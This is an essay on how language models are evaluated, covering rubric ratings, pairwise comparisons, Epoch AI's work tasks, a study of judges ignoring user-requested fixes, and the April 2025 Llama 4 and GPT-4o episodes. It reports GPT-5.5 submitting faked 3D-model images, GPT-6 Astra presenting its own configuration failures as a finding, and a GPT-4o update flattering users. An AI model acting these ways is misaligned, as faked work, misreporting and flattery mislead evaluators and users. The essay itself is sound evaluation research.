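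The Center for AI Safety also tested whether language models could replace the human reviewers. It calibrated the automated reviewers on older models, then used them to judge the new ones. The automated reviewers ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated acceptance rates, by a factor of almost 3 for GPT-5.5 and about 2.5 for Opus 4.8. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model file and inspecting its geometry. A reviewer who looks only at the images will miss the problem, whether comparing the work with a reference or scoring it on its own.

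### Ratings with a detailed rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) takes the other route and gives ratings a clearer standard. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors helped to write criteria for what a good reply to each should contain or avoid. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a user describes the symptoms of a heart attack and the reply is assessed like this:

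```
tells the user to call an ambulance      +10   met
asks how long the symptoms have lasted    +5   met
explains what to do while waiting         +5   not met
recommends a drug that could do harm      −8   met

score: (10 + 5 − 8) / (10 + 5 + 5) = 35%
```

OpenAI's o3 scored highest in the first results, at 60%, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. A point on this scale is easier to interpret than a step from 4 to 5 on a rating scale, because a reader can look up what the model did to get it.

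The total still has no passing mark. In the example, a second reply that asks about the symptoms and explains what to do while waiting, but never mentions an ambulance, would score 50%. It would rank above the first reply, although a doctor might reject both. HealthBench also grades only the reply, so its scores don't measure whether patients understood the advice, followed it or got better.

### Models that change places between tests of useful work

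The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure whether an employer would accept a model's work, using itself as the employer. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and had one attempt per task without human help.

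In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score a model's work by the share of rubric items it meets, and the rubric contains what Epoch would expect of a human employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 65%. They point out that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to replacing anyone, since the models may have met the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a report with an error like that could meet many rubric items and still be worthless.

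In November, Epoch tested the successors of both models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be poor judges of such work.

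Other tests put the same models in different orders. GPT-6 Astra is slightly ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's index (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), but behind it on AA-Briefcase, a private test of realistic knowledge work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For the newer pair, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads on GDPx, a set of 206 specialist tasks in 11 fields such as chip design, law and biology.

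| Test | GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's benchmark index | Astra ahead, 166 to 164 | About level |
| Epoch's own work tasks | Level at 65% | Fable ahead by 17 points |
| AA-Briefcase | Fable ahead | Not compared here |
| GDPx | Not compared here | Astra ahead |

The protocol alone can't explain these differences, because the tests also use different tasks, tools and budgets. Some of the gaps may be noise. With 11 tasks, scoring 80 points lower on one task lowers a model's average by about 7 points. If the November round was about as small, two or three such tasks could account for the whole 17-point gap.

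Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan and colleagues similarly call GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, even though it leads GDPx overall. A company that mainly writes software could therefore be better off with the model that ranks lower on average.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.2 a record 174 on the index, up from 166 for Fable 5.1 in October. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in October, and its successor gained about five points to draw level with Fable 5.2. If the work tasks were comparable in both rounds, Anthropic's model improved on them by 17 points and OpenAI's by none, so progress on benchmarks translated into better work only for Anthropic.

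AA-Briefcase gives the gaps between models in Elo points, which have the same limitation as a win rate. GPT-6 Astra is about 85 points above OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. By the standard Elo formula, that lead corresponds to winning 62% of the time:

```
1 / (1 + 10^(−85/400)) = 0.62
```

This is a substantial improvement, but the figure would be the same whether clients accepted nearly all of the work or hardly any of it.

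### Fixing the user's problem and losing the comparison

In all these tests, the evaluators wrote the tasks or chose them in advance. Real conversations contain another kind of evidence, because users often complain when an answer is wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used such complaints to test whether a judge prefers the answer that solves the problem. (Don-Yehiya also led the study of reference models described earlier.)

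The researchers extracted complaints from a public collection of real chats and kept those that would apply to anyone asking the same question, such as one about a factual error. They dropped personal preferences, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. For each of 1,000 cases, a model then revised the faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once with only the conversation. The large reviser was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the small one was Qwen3-8B.

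A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessed the revisions in two ways. It read the complaint with one revision and decided whether the revision dealt with the complaint. Separately, it saw both revisions in random order, without the complaint, and chose the better one or called a tie.

The researchers repeated the procedure with 2,000 answers, each containing a planted error. They took o3's answers to 500 difficult prompts from Arena-Hard and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each. It swapped cause and effect, removed an essential detail, replaced a name or number, or reversed a piece of logic. In one answer with a detail removed, a database command that should delete only inactive users deletes all users. Gemini also wrote a short complaint explaining the correction in the style of a hurried user.

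| Errors and reviser | Fixed with complaint | Fixed without | Judge preferred revision with complaint | Judge preferred revision without | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, large | 89% | 70% | 32.5% | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| Real, small | 53% | 26% | 35.0% | 51.8% | 13.2% |
| Planted, large | 95.6% | 86.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% | 35.0% |
| Planted, small | 80.8% | 49.2% | 51.2% | 34.3% | 14.5% |

Seeing the complaint always helped the reviser fix the problem, yet in three of the four settings the judge preferred the revisions made without it. The exception was the small reviser with planted errors. (For that setting, the paper's text gives fix rates of 77.9% and 42.7% instead of those in its tables, but the direction is the same.)

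Such a preference need not be a mistake. Both revisions often fixed the problem, and the one written without the complaint may have been better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked separately at cases in which only the revision with the complaint fixed the problem. Here the judge should nearly always choose that revision. The totals also let us calculate how often it did so in all the other cases, assuming that the percentages cover every revision:

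| Errors and reviser | Judge chose the revision with the complaint when only it fixed the problem | Judge chose it in all other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Real, large | 34% of 215 | 32% of 785 |
| Real, small | 54% of 274 | 28% of 726 |
| Planted, large | 55% of 205 | 24% of 1,795 |
| Planted, small | 81% of 574 | 39% of 1,426 |

In three settings, a revision's chance of winning roughly doubled when it was the only one to fix the problem. The judge evidently detected many of the corrections but missed many others. With real complaints and the large reviser, fixing the problem made almost no difference.

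That result is the most striking and also the least certain. Human annotators agreed well with the model about which planted errors had been fixed (kappa 0.81), but much less about which real complaints had been (kappa 0.24). Some complaints call an answer wrong without giving a correction, so the model had little to check the revision against. If many of the "fixed" labels are wrong, the judge may have been right to ignore the supposed fixes.

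The planted errors suggest why the judge fails. When it compared o3's original answer with a version that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original 96.6–99.4% of the time, so it could usually detect the error when nothing else had changed. But a revision changes many things at once. Without a complaint to direct them, the models made relatively more changes to tone, length and layout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judge gave this polish too much weight, much as other judges did with distractor features.

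A judge is also more likely to miss an error that it could not have corrected without help. Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions in cases where only the revision written with the complaint fixed the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases when it had been able to fix the same error without help, and in 72.2% when it had needed the complaint.

This is good evidence that a revision can win a comparison without solving the user's problem, but it doesn't show that ratings would do better. The two tasks differed in information as well as in protocol, because only the judge that checked single revisions was given the complaint. No judge rated the revisions without the complaint, and such ratings might well have missed the same errors. The study also doesn't show that people would choose as the judge did. The researchers tried having people compare the revisions on a small scale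 and found it very difficult, because the answers were long and the topics often required expertise.

### Two models that users liked

If language models are poor at predicting what helps people, evaluators could ask the people themselves. Two episodes from April 2025, one involving comparisons and the other ratings, show how that can go wrong.

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick that month and advertised its second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, as the public voting site was then called. The score came from an experimental chat version that differed from the model people could download. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference, and published more than 2,000 of the contests for others to read. Many of the experimental model's winning answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version ranked about 32nd when LMArena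 added it.

The votes were real and did measure which answer visitors liked better, but visitors usually vote before trying out either answer. The episode also shows that a developer can tune a model to win such votes, and that a high rank for one version is weak evidence about another version with almost the same name.

In the second case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April that made the model noticeably more flattering. The model praised poor ideas and reinforced people's doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI later wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

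A thumbs-up is a rating on a two-point scale that a real user gives to a single answer, so it is about as close as a rating gets to actual use. It still rewarded the wrong thing, because people often like answers that agree with them. Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard automated evaluations also looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked flattery and released the update anyway.

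Neither case is a controlled comparison of protocols, but both count against the idea that ratings are safer than comparisons because most users see one answer at a time. A judge who rates a single flattering answer may overlook the flattery or enjoy it. To detect the harm, someone has to check what the advice led to, or at least whether it was true.

### What to report for a given decision

An organisation deciding whether to hand a task over to a model needs to know how often the work is acceptable. Hong and colleagues pass a task only if it scores 100% on the rubric. They count a score of 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work at that level. By that reasoning, an evaluator should report how many tasks met the full standard as well as the average score. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from its test and now partly automates that step,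 because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

The tasks should come from the organisation's own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends choosing tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test to track improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 rank differently on Epoch's tasks than on GDPx, so a test designed for someone else's work may lead the organisation to choose the wrong model.

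When people will work with the model, the relevant result is what they achieve with it. In METR's template, the evaluator randomly assigns people to models, gives them all the same task and reports how long each group takes to reach the same result. A pilot with a few colleagues may be too small to distinguish two similar models, but it does measure time saved.

Language models can still do much of the judging if the evaluator only needs to rank the models being tested. The automated reviewers of the Remote Labor Index ranked models roughly correctly but greatly overestimated how much of the models' work a client would accept. According to 新智元, the Center for AI Safety concluded that the automated reviewers could not replace human ones. Evaluators therefore need to check an automated judge's acceptance rates against human verdicts on the same models, because a judge calibrated on older models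 may not be accurate on newer ones.

A developer who trains on user feedback should report how many of the users' problems the new version fixes, as well as its win rate. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured both, and they urge the field to develop interactive evaluations and specialised reward models that give credit for such fixes. OpenAI drew a similar lesson about public releases from the GPT-4o update. It said it would in future block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if those concerns came only from testers' impressions and the results from users looked good.
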